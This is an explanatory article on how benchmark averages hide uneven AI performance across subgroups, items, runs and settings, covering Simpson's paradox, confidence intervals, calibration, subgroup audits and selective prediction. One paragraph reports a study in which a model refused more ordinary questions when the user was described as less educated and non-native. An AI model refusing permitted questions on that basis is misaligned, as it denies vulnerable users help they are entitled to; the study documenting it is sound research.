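# Uneven and uncertain model performance: why benchmark averages hide it and how selective prediction exposes it

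## What does a benchmark average leave out?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to test artificial intelligence (AI) models. In the simplest design, a model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its score is the average over all items, or the percentage it got right. Developers publish these percentages when they release a model, leaderboards rank models by them, and buyers and regulators consult them when deciding whether a model is fit for a job.

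Two models with the same average score can fail on different questions. One may miss a fifth of the questions in every category, while another does well on most questions but badly on those in one language or about one disease. To find such differences, evaluators can report scores by subgroup, a set of inputs or people that share an attribute such as language, subject or age. They can also let the model decline to answer when it is unsure, which researchers call selective prediction, and measure how the error rate falls as the model answers fewer questions.

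### The average as a weighted sum

Suppose an evaluator sorts the items into k subgroups that do not overlap. Write w₁ for the share of items in subgroup 1 and a₁ for the model's accuracy there, and so on for the rest. Then:

overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) describe a benchmark score as a weighted average of subgroup scores, where each weight is the subgroup's share of the benchmark's items. The benchmark's creators therefore set the weights, often unintentionally, by collecting more of some kinds of questions than others. A user's questions may come in a very different mix.

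Take a benchmark with 900 common questions and 100 rare ones.

| | Common questions | Rare questions | Benchmark score | Score where half the questions are rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% (720 right) | 80% (80 right) | 80% | 80% |
| Model B | 86% (774 right) | 26% (26 right) | 80% | 56% |

If r is the share of rare questions, model B's accuracy is 86 − 60r percent. It equals model A's only at r = 0.1, the benchmark's mix. B is more accurate for users who ask a smaller share of rare questions and A for users who ask a larger share, so choosing between them requires knowing the user's mix. This calculation assumes that accuracy within each subgroup stays the same when the mix changes. If a hospital's rare cases are harder than the benchmark's, reweighting will still overestimate accuracy.

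In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023), Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues describe a real system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. If the same system had been tested only on light-skinned faces, its score would have been much higher. They also point out that a plain average across tasks implies a judgement about how important each task is. In BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, sports understanding counts as much as causal reasoning.

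Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried to measure how well an average represents its parts. They grouped the items of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks into clusters on which a model behaves similarly and measured the model's accuracy on each. They then gave each cluster a mass that grows with its size and shrinks as its accuracy departs from the overall mean. Their index, Harmony, is the entropy of those masses, which measures how evenly they are spread on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers removed overly similar items, accuracy shifted substantially on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, but stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. However, they pruned low-Harmony benchmarks more heavily, so the pruning itself may explain some of the contrast. The index also does not separate uneven accuracy from uneven subgroup sizes. For the two kinds of question in the example,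 Harmony is about 0.17 for model B. It is only 0.47 for model A, even though that model's average holds for any mix of questions, because nine-tenths of the items are of one kind.

### Simpson's paradox

When two models face different mixes of easy and hard questions, their averages can rank them in the wrong order. If a firm's staff send most of their hard questions to model C and most of their easy ones to model D, C can get a smaller share of its answers right overall even if it is more accurate than D on both kinds of question.

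| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 190 of 200 (95%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 670 of 1,000 (67%) |
| Model D | 720 of 800 (90%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 820 of 1,000 (82%) |

Model C is more accurate on both easy and hard questions, yet D leads by 15 points overall. If both models answered an even mix of easy and hard questions, C would score 77.5% and D 70%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the overall death rate among people with known infections was higher in Italy than in China, but the rate within every age group was higher in China.

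Someone who has to pick one model for all questions should pick C. The 2021 paper *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* states the general rule, known as the sure-thing principle, that a method that helps in every case must also help on average, whatever the mix of cases, provided both sides of the comparison have the same mix. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise explains that no reversal can occur when both sides have identical weights, so if two models answer the same items, the one that does better in every category cannot have the lower average accuracy. A reversal becomes possible when people compare scores from different editions of a benchmark, take scores from usage logs, or compare models that skipped different questions. Simulations cited in the encyclopedia put the chance of a reversal at no more than about 3%, but they draw their tables at random, while staff who send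 hard questions to the stronger model do not assign questions at random.

An aggregate result can also hide a loss without any reversal. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The analysis showed no such spillover when all contexts were pooled. When the researchers separated the contexts, they found significant deterioration in ambiguous ones for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. The paper cites Simpson's paradox, but its result is milder than a full reversal, in which a model wins in every subgroup and loses overall.

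### Four sources of variation

A benchmark average hides more than differences between subgroups, such as model B's 86% and 26%. Within a subgroup, some items are harder than others. On a single item, results can differ between repeated runs, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Results also differ between settings, the conditions in which someone uses or tests the model, such as the hospital, the wording of the prompt, the available tools and the kind of user.

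For items and runs, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses a standard identity from probability theory:

total variance = variance between items + average variance between runs on the same item

One run cannot separate the two parts. Suppose model E always gets the same 80 out of 100 items right and the other 20 wrong, while model F has an 80% chance of success on every item in every run. Both average 80%, and both have a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, but all of that variance is between items for E and between runs for F. If the user has some way to check the answer, asking again is sensible with F but pointless with E.

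Real benchmarks show a weaker version of the same contrast. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a statistical model to separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of language models averaged roughly 83%. One task consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other of arguments that the model must judge valid or invalid. Results on the same question were more consistent for the table problems, but results also varied more from one table problem to another than from one argument to another.

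Variation across settings is harder to measure because a single benchmark run uses only one prompt format and one set of tools.

### Real differences and chance differences

Every measured score carries some error from testing finitely many items and runs. That error is estimation uncertainty. Heterogeneity is the name for real differences in performance between items, subgroups or settings. For one subgroup the two combine like this:

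measured accuracy = overall accuracy + real departure + chance error

More testing reduces chance error but does not change a real departure from the average. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, treat separating systematic heterogeneity from sampling noise as the basic statistical problem in the area, to be addressed before deciding what to do about the differences.

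The usual measure of chance error is the standard error, which is roughly how far a measured proportion tends to fall from the value that unlimited testing would give. For a proportion p measured on n independent items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Model A's 80% on 1,000 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so Model A's runs from 77.5% to 82.5%. If evaluators drew many fresh sets of similar items and built an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

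Models A and B have the same overall interval. It is narrow and valid for the average, but it doesn't show that B scores only 26% on the rare questions. For those questions alone, the interval is about 17% to 35% for B and about 72% to 88% for A. These ranges are far apart, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

It is just as easy to mistake chance differences between subgroups for real ones. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on everything, and an evaluator sorts 1,000 items into 20 subgroups of 50. Each subgroup score has a standard error of 5.7 points, and the best and worst subgroups will typically differ by about 21 points by chance alone. Bi and colleagues warn that small groups are both hard to estimate and easy to discover by chance. An evaluator who searches many subgroups and reports the worst will therefore nearly always report an alarming score.

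An interval also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for benchmark accuracy reflects only the variation between runs, because the questions are fixed. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also reflects chance in which questions were included. When NIST compared models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most people who quote a score are interested in generalized accuracy, so they need the wider interval.

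ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the site of Canada's department for innovation and industry, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, with an interval from 74% to 89%. (The formula above gives 76% to 90%. The post's figures match the Wilson interval, a variant that works better in small samples.) The post adds that a rival with 87 right might be no better, since the two intervals overlap. Checking for overlap is reasonable when the two scores are all an evaluator has, but if both models answered the same questions, comparing their answers to each question can detect smaller differences. Wang calculates how much smaller for models near 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. An evaluator who treats the scores as unrelated needs a difference of about 11 points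 to pass the usual 5% test of significance. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Readers who have only the two percentages can't make these finer comparisons.

### Confidence score, calibration and discrimination

A breakdown by subgroup shows users which kinds of question a model often gets wrong, and a confidence score can help them spot individual answers that may be wrong. The score is a number, such as 0.9 or 0.4, that should be higher for answers that are more likely to be right. Evaluators can compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, or ask the model how sure it is.

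Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. A model that gives 100 answers at 0.9 confidence is well calibrated at that level if about 90 are right, and overconfident if only 70 are.

Discrimination is how well the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model gives three right answers with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers with scores of 0.7 and 0.4. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score that carries no information about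 correctness has an AUROC of 0.5.

A model can have good calibration but no discrimination, meaning that its confidence scores don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose model B gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. It gets 80% of the benchmark right, so its calibration there is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5. On the rare questions its confidence is still 0.8, but its accuracy is 26%. Calibration over the whole benchmark hides this gap because it is an average that weights questions the same way accuracy does.

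If B now gives its answers a confidence score of 0.86 on common questions and 0.26 on rare ones, it is calibrated within both subgroups and its AUROC rises to about 0.67. A user could then withhold B's answer whenever the score is below 0.5. Selective prediction is a rule of this kind, and its value depends on whether the scores are lower where the model is weak.

### The uses of an average, and the case for item-level results

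An average is the right number for many purposes. It uses every item, so it has less chance error than a subgroup score. A subgroup with a tenth of the items has a standard error about three times as large. If a benchmark's items stay fixed, so do the weights of its subgroups, and researchers can rank models and track progress over the years without worrying about Simpson's paradox. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that aggregate figures give information at a glance and make comparison simple. To rank models by fifty subgroup scores, someone must first decide how to weight them. A researcher testing whether a new training method helped may need only a reliable measure of the change in the overall score.

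McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, distinguish benchmarks that measure scientific progress from those that inform users' decisions about whether to use a model. They reviewed 26 popular benchmarks and judged that each left users at significant risk of drawing a wrong or unsupported conclusion about a model. These are expert judgements, and five reviewers who scored the same benchmark separately agreed only moderately.

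Burnell and colleagues' two main demands were that researchers report breakdowns over the features likely to affect performance and release the result for every item. They also asked benchmark designers to vary those features systematically and publish the labels, since researchers can't break down a score by a feature that wasn't recorded. One of their examples is a breast-cancer screening system that outperformed six radiologists overall but missed several cancers that all six had caught. The overall comparison leaves out those misses, which a hospital would want to know about when deciding whether to replace a human reader with the system or add it as a second reader.

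The article cites a 2018 analysis that found full evaluation results in only 4% of papers at leading AI venues, though an analysis that old is weak evidence about current practice. The article attributes the lack of detail to leaderboards, tight page limits and researchers' fear that others will find flaws in their systems. It also acknowledges that labelling items takes labour, and that analysts who divide data into small subsets must choose the important features in advance and correct for the number of comparisons they make. Melanie Mitchell, a co-author, told the Santa Fe Institute that new publication habits won't be enough, because so much AI development happens in industry.

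*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) takes the argument further, calling for item-level release as the default and backing this with an archive, OpenEval, of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. For items in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, the researchers checked whether models that did well on the rest of the test also did well on the item in question. On some items the relation was absent or negative, which is a reason to check for ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key. They also examined 1,000 simple deduction puzzles about which animal fears which. The puzzles fell into three clusters according to how models performed on them, and the clusters closely followed the correct answer. One contained only puzzles whose answer was "sheep", and another contained almost only puzzles whose answer was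 "wolf". Some of the differences in score apparently came from models' leanings towards particular animals rather than from skill at deduction, which a single percentage for the whole set would not show.

NIST announced a draft guide to benchmark testing in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March 2026. Princeton University researchers replied that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" and asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective. They drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and call their findings preliminary.

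The main objection to item-level release is that public questions can end up in the training data of later models and contaminate the test. The OpenEval paper argues that developers can filter out items they know about, and that evaluators can hold some items back or release them after a delay. ISED is less optimistic, arguing in its post that contamination risk falls substantially only if evaluators withhold a large proportion of the test set. The objection seems strong against publishing questions and answers but much weaker against publishing results, because an outsider can recompute a score for a different mix of users with only each item's subgroup labels and a record of whether the model got it right. An evaluator could release that information and keep every question private. However, it would not have revealed the problem with the animal puzzles, which the researchers found only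 because they could see the answers.

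## How much does performance differ between groups, subjects and settings?

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well three commercial systems classified faces as male or female. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, which they labelled by gender and skin type. One system was 90% accurate overall but had a 34.5% error rate on darker-skinned women.

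| Error rate | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Splitting the photographs by one attribute at a time would have shown only part of the gap. Microsoft's system misclassified 10.7% of all women and 12.9% of all darker-skinned people, but its error rate for darker-skinned women was well above both. Evaluators therefore have to test combinations of attributes, although each added attribute leaves fewer people in each subgroup and widens the error bars.

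Evaluators also need to know which attributes matter. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) studied a classifier that looks for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it, was 0.87. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it. AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, who are the ones a hospital most needs to find. The dataset had no label for drains, so the researchers had to look at the images and add one.

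### Language and type of user

Evaluators can ask a language model the same question in different languages or on behalf of different people. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages. Models did well in widely used languages and worse in those with little training text, with gaps of up to 24.3%. Because the questions are identical, a harder mix of topics can't explain the gaps, though poor translation could explain some of the difference.

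In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short invented biography of the user before each question. They varied the person's education, command of English and country, but kept the question and its language the same. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, refused about 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated non-native English speaker, and under 4% when there was no biography. Only the biography changed, so it must have caused the difference. However, real users rarely introduce themselves this way, and the models in the study are now more than two years old.

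### Subjects within one benchmark

Benchmarks often come without subject labels, or with labels too broad to be useful. The Harmony index, which measures how evenly a model performs across a benchmark, starts by finding the subjects automatically. Uzunoğlu and colleagues take the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words as it works through the correct answer to each question, and average them over the words of the answer. Two questions count as similar if these averaged distributions, p and q, are close:

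similarity = exp(−(τ/2) × [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)])

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and τ is a scaling factor set from the median divergence. A clustering algorithm then groups similar questions, trying every number of clusters from 2 to 20 and keeping the number that separates the groups most cleanly.

Let wᵢ be cluster i's share of the questions, aᵢ the model's accuracy there and μ its overall accuracy. Then:

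Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²)

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / (w₁K₁ + … + wₖKₖ)

Harmony = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

The width b is a typical distance of the cluster accuracies from their median, with a floor of 2 percentage points. Because b grows with the spread, four equal clusters at 60%, 70%, 90% and 100% have the same Harmony as four at 76%, 78%, 82% and 84%. With two clusters of equal size, Harmony is always 1, even if the model gets everything right in one and everything wrong in the other, because both are equally far from the mean. The researchers say they designed the index to describe the distribution of performance, not the size of the gaps. Readers need the cluster scores to see how badly a model does in its worst subject.

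The clusters seem to reflect meaning. The researchers wrote a test set in which each question had two paraphrases and two look-alikes with similar wording but a different answer. Their similarity measure identified 77.7% of the paraphrases and mistook 2.1% of the look-alikes for paraphrases. When they clustered the 19 benchmarks using only the question text, without the model's predictions, the Harmony scores correlated at 0.90 with the original scores.

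They also repeated the rebalancing experiment with the same share of questions removed from every benchmark, from 10% up to 50%, so that heavier pruning of some benchmarks could not explain the result. Accuracy on low-Harmony benchmarks still shifted by statistically significant amounts, while accuracy on high-Harmony ones rarely did. A shift means that the score depends on the mix of questions, but the rebalanced mix isn't necessarily closer to what any user would ask.

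The cluster scores for individual models are more informative than the index. These scores are for three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, on the anatomy questions in MMLU. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Cluster | Questions | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All anatomy | 135 | 62.2% | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| General anatomy and terminology | 43 | 79.1% | 76.7% | 86.0% |
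| Head and neck | 29 | 34.5% | 62.1% | 82.8% |
| Skeleton | 19 | 47.4% | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Kidneys | 14 | 100% | 92.9% | 92.9% |

The 8B model scores 9 points higher overall than the 4B model, a gain of 12 questions, 8 of which are about the head and neck. On general anatomy, the largest cluster, the 8B model answered one fewer question correctly. Someone who read only the averages would conclude that it was better in every area of anatomy.

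Uzunoğlu and colleagues also point to clusters where a weaker model beats a stronger one. In college physics, Qwen3-4B trails Qwen3-14B by 11 points overall but beats it on special relativity, 71.4% to 57.1%, and on electromagnetism, 83.3% to 66.7%. Those two clusters have only 14 and 6 questions, so the smaller model's lead is three questions in total, which could easily be due to chance.

Larger models were not reliably more even. Harmony fell with size in the Qwen and Llama families and rose with size in Gemma and OLMo. In two OLMo models tracked during training, Harmony dipped early and then rose steadily while average accuracy changed only slightly, so a model can become more even with little change in its average score.

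### Different models lead on different questions

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) begin *The Capability Frontier* by comparing two models on medical subjects in MMLU. GPT-4-base scored higher on medical genetics (97.0% to 92.0%) and anatomy (85.2% to 84.4%), while Med-PaLM 2 scored higher on professional medicine (95.2% to 93.8%) and college medicine (83.2% to 80.9%). These leads amount to 5, 1, 4 and 4 questions, respectively. They are too small to show that the models have different strengths, which would take a larger experiment with repeated runs.

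For that experiment, they ran 21 language models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks of coding, reasoning, medicine, factual accuracy, instruction following and computer tasks. They then asked how well a selector would do if it knew each model's true chance of success on each question and always chose the model most likely to succeed.

The obvious way to estimate this is to take the highest of the 21 measured success rates on each question and average over questions. That estimate is too high. Suppose all 21 models have exactly a 50% chance on some question. Over ten runs each, the luckiest model will get about 7.9 right on average, so the estimate credits the selector with 79% when no choice of model could do better than 50%. Economists and decision analysts know this effect as the optimizer's curse. For measurements with bell-shaped noise, Fowler and colleagues give an approximate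 size:

bias ≈ σ√(2 log L / G)

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single run, L the number of models and G the number of runs. Adding models increases the bias slowly, and quadrupling the runs halves it.

To correct for the bias, they computed the estimate for different numbers of runs, fitted a curve, and extrapolated it to infinitely many. In simulations, the bias followed a simple power law only after about 50 runs. They had only ten, so they used a more flexible curve and checked it on synthetic data with a known answer. The correction lowered the selector's average only slightly, from 89.4% to 88.8%. It was largest on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where the estimate fell from 53.6% to 49.1%.

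The selector averaged 88.8%, compared with 82.4% for whichever model did best on each benchmark. Its lead was 16 points on MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculations (86.4% against 70.5%), and less than one point on TruthfulQA. The gap is real, but the paper's headline numbers make it look bigger. The "54% error reduction" is an average of percentage reductions, and some of the largest come from benchmarks where the best model already scored near 100%. The average error rate falls from 17.6% to 11.2%, a reduction of 36%. The 82% in the paper's subtitle is for a setup in which every model makes ten attempts at every question and a free and infallible judge picks out a correct answer.

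No single model was best on every benchmark. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, 69%. Most of the improvement over using one model for everything comes from choosing the right model for each benchmark, which anyone with benchmark scores can do. A smaller part comes from choosing a model for each question, which requires a selector that doesn't yet exist. All the authors list an affiliation with Martian, a company that builds software for routing questions between models.

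Some of the question-by-question gain may also come from a preference for certain answer options rather than from expertise. On a multiple-choice question that no model understands, a model that leans towards option C will be right on every run if the answer is C. Correcting for noise between runs doesn't remove this effect.

### Hospitals and users

A model can also do worse in a new setting. Hundreds of American hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, a proprietary tool that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold examined, the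 model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Some of the drop may come from the labels, because the developer and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently.

A general-purpose language model's performance may depend most on who is using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the public one of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. The participants had to name the condition and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or stay at home. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they liked.

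| | Models given the scenario directly | Participants using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

The participants with a language model did no better than the control group. The scenarios were the same in both columns, so the 60-point drop in identifying conditions came from the conversation. People left out symptoms or didn't pick the right suggestion from those the model offered. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model, but neither these simulations nor standard medical benchmarks predicted the failures. All three models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but higher medical exam scores wouldn't show this.

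### A correlation that reverses inside a dataset

A hospital that can't test every model on its own patients might pick the one with the best score elsewhere. Research on image classifiers seemed to support this. Across many models and datasets, those with higher accuracy on data from the same source as their training data also had higher accuracy on data from a new source. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line. Many took it as a sign that misleading cues, or spurious correlations, are rare. These are features that go with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere, like the chest drain, or daylight in photographs of a particular animal. If models relied heavily on such cues, the ones that exploited them best would score well on data from the training source and poorly on data from a new one.

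Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averaging can produce the pattern. In an invented example of this effect, a hospital adopts three models trained elsewhere, and a cue they learned fails for three-quarters of its patients.

| | Accuracy at home | New hospital, cue fails (75% of patients) | New hospital, other patients (25%) | New hospital, everyone |
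|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 70% | 72% | 50% | 66.5% |
| Model H | 80% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Model J | 90% | 68% | 90% | 73.5% |

The model that performs best at the original hospital also performs best across all patients at the new one, but it performs worst for three-quarters of them. The remaining quarter determines the overall ranking because the models differ by 40 points in that group and by only 4 points in the larger one.

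To look for such subsets in real data, Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which unfamiliar items each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, gives every item a weight s between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

correlation(familiar accuracy, accuracy on selected items) + λ(S − sum of weights)²

The second term keeps the number of selected items close to a target S. They used one group of models to choose the items and a separate group to measure the correlation. In the table, a subset counts as reversed if its correlation is −0.3 or lower.

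| Task | Unfamiliar items | Largest reversed subset found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumours in tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Wildlife at a new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects drawn as sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, models were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth from another hospital system. The correlation between accuracy on the old collections and the new one was 0.86 over all images and −0.60 in the subset of 55,000. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a summary from MIT EECS at the researchers' university, reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. This result concerns ranking and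 does not imply that good models fail three-quarters of patients, because the worst model in a subset may be only a few points behind the best, as the invented example shows.

Two checks suggest that the reversals are not just a product of the search's flexibility. Random subsets of the same sizes kept the strong positive correlation, and the search found almost no reversal in the sketches. The reversal also held in new models whose architectures differed from those used to choose the subsets, though the correlations weakened. However, choosing and testing used the same items, so the experiment does not show whether the reversal would hold for new patients.

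The evidence for reversals so far comes from classifiers trained on one task, and they may not occur in every kind of model. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested general vision-language models that had not been trained specifically for these tasks, the correlation in the selected subsets was strongly positive, at 0.94 for the chest X-rays. They warn against reading this as robustness, since both halves of the data may be equally unlike the models' training data, or equally like it if the public datasets were included.

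An earlier experiment shows the same tension between two known groups, without any search. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of six datasets in which a majority group made up about 90% of the training examples. In one dataset, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, so the background was a misleading cue for outdoor cats and indoor dogs. Majority and minority accuracy followed a curve when plotted against each other, and along part of it, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority. If a model gains 2 points on the majority and loses 5 on the minority, its accuracy rises by 1.3 points on data with the 90/10 mix but falls by 1.5 points on an even mix.

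A hospital without labelled cases of its own has few ways to check for this. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for estimating a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. Most worked well on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural changes, such as a new camera location or a different population.

### Harder cases, noisier labels or a worse model?

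A model can score lower on one subgroup because that subgroup has more hard cases, even if the model is equally accurate on comparable cases from every subgroup. Suppose a model is right on 90% of mild cases and 60% of severe ones, whoever the patient is. It will score 84% in a group where a fifth of the cases are severe and 72% in a group where three-fifths are. The 12-point gap disappears when the evaluator compares cases of equal severity. The second group still gets a higher share of wrong answers, which matters to anyone deciding whether to use the model, but retraining the model on more patients from that group may not help.

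The comparison depends on how evaluators measure difficulty. If they call a case hard because models get it wrong, they can attribute any gap to difficulty. Differences in photo quality between countries might have explained the gaps Buolamwini and Gebru found, so they repeated the analysis using only South African parliamentarians, whose official portraits were similar in quality. Error rates were still highest for darker-skinned women. The studies of translated questions, invented biographies and medical scenarios avoid the problem by keeping the case fixed and changing only the language or the person.

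Comparing models on the same items also helps explain a low score. Qwen3-4B got 34.5% on the head and neck questions and the 14B model got 82.8%, so most of those questions must be answerable and correctly labelled. The smaller model's low score is therefore a gap in its own knowledge. A subgroup where every model and every human expert does badly is more likely to be hard or badly labelled.

*OODBench* (2026) measured how far the performance of nine vision-language models dropped on hard images and on unfamiliar ones. The drops on hard images had 4.6 times as much variance between models (p = 0.02), and the models with the largest drops on one kind of image did not necessarily have the largest drops on the other. This suggests that difficulty and unfamiliarity are different things. The evidence is limited because it comes from only nine models, and the variance test treats the two sets of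 drops as independent even though they come from the same models.

Noisy labels leave a recognisable trace. If a share e of the labels in a two-way task is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a will appear to have accuracy

measured accuracy = e + a(1 − 2e)

If 10% of labels are wrong, a model that is 90% accurate scores 82% and one that is 70% accurate scores 66%. Random label errors shrink the difference between models but can't put the worse one ahead unless more than half the labels are wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues ran a similar test for their reversed subsets. They selected the items that models most often got wrong, which should include many hard cases and bad labels, and found a correlation near zero. General difficulty therefore doesn't explain the strongly negative correlations in their own subsets.

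Their test does not rule out wrong labels on particular images. A better model is more likely to give the true answer on a mislabelled X-ray and be marked wrong, so a search for negative correlations will tend to keep such images. The known medical labels do not settle the question. One group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was only slightly more common in the selected subset (68%) than in the full set (61%). Radiologists could check directly by relabelling a random sample of the 55,000 images.

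Sometimes the outcome itself is uncertain, and no model could predict it from the available data. Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*, trained many copies of a model to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, changing nothing but the random seed. The copies had nearly identical overall scores and good calibration, yet for some patients their predictions ranged widely, enough to change the recommended decision. If λ is the risk of death that a copy predicts for a patient, then across copies:

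total variance = average of λ(1 − λ) + variance of λ

The first term is uncertainty about the outcome and the second is disagreement between the copies. If every copy predicts a 50% risk, the terms are 0.25 and 0, and the outcome looks unpredictable from the patient's records. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 0.25, but the terms are 0.09 and 0.16. Most of the uncertainty then comes from chance differences in training, and more data or a better method might remove it. Agreement between the copies is weaker evidence about the source of the uncertainty, because copies trained on the same records can all learn the same misleading cue.

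To show that a cue is responsible, researchers have to change the cue and hold everything else fixed. Liang and colleagues built versions of a training set in which the cue appeared with the label more or less often. The curve relating majority to minority accuracy bent more sharply as that link grew stronger. The kinds of image in each group stayed the same, so harder cases in the minority could not explain the change.

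## How much does performance on the same question vary, and do better models vary less?

Models E and F, from the earlier example, both average 80%, but E solves the same questions every time while F has an 80% chance on each one. If a user picks a question at random and asks it five times, E answers correctly all five times with probability 0.80, and F does so with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

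Evaluators can find out which pattern a real model is closer to by running each question several times. If p is the model's chance of success on a question, then:

chance of k successes in a row = average of pᵏ over the questions

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over the questions

Outcome consistency is 1 for a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and 0 for one that it gets right half the time. If p is the probability that the model gets the question right, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is 1 minus four times the variance between runs on the same question.

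| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
| Five successes in five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

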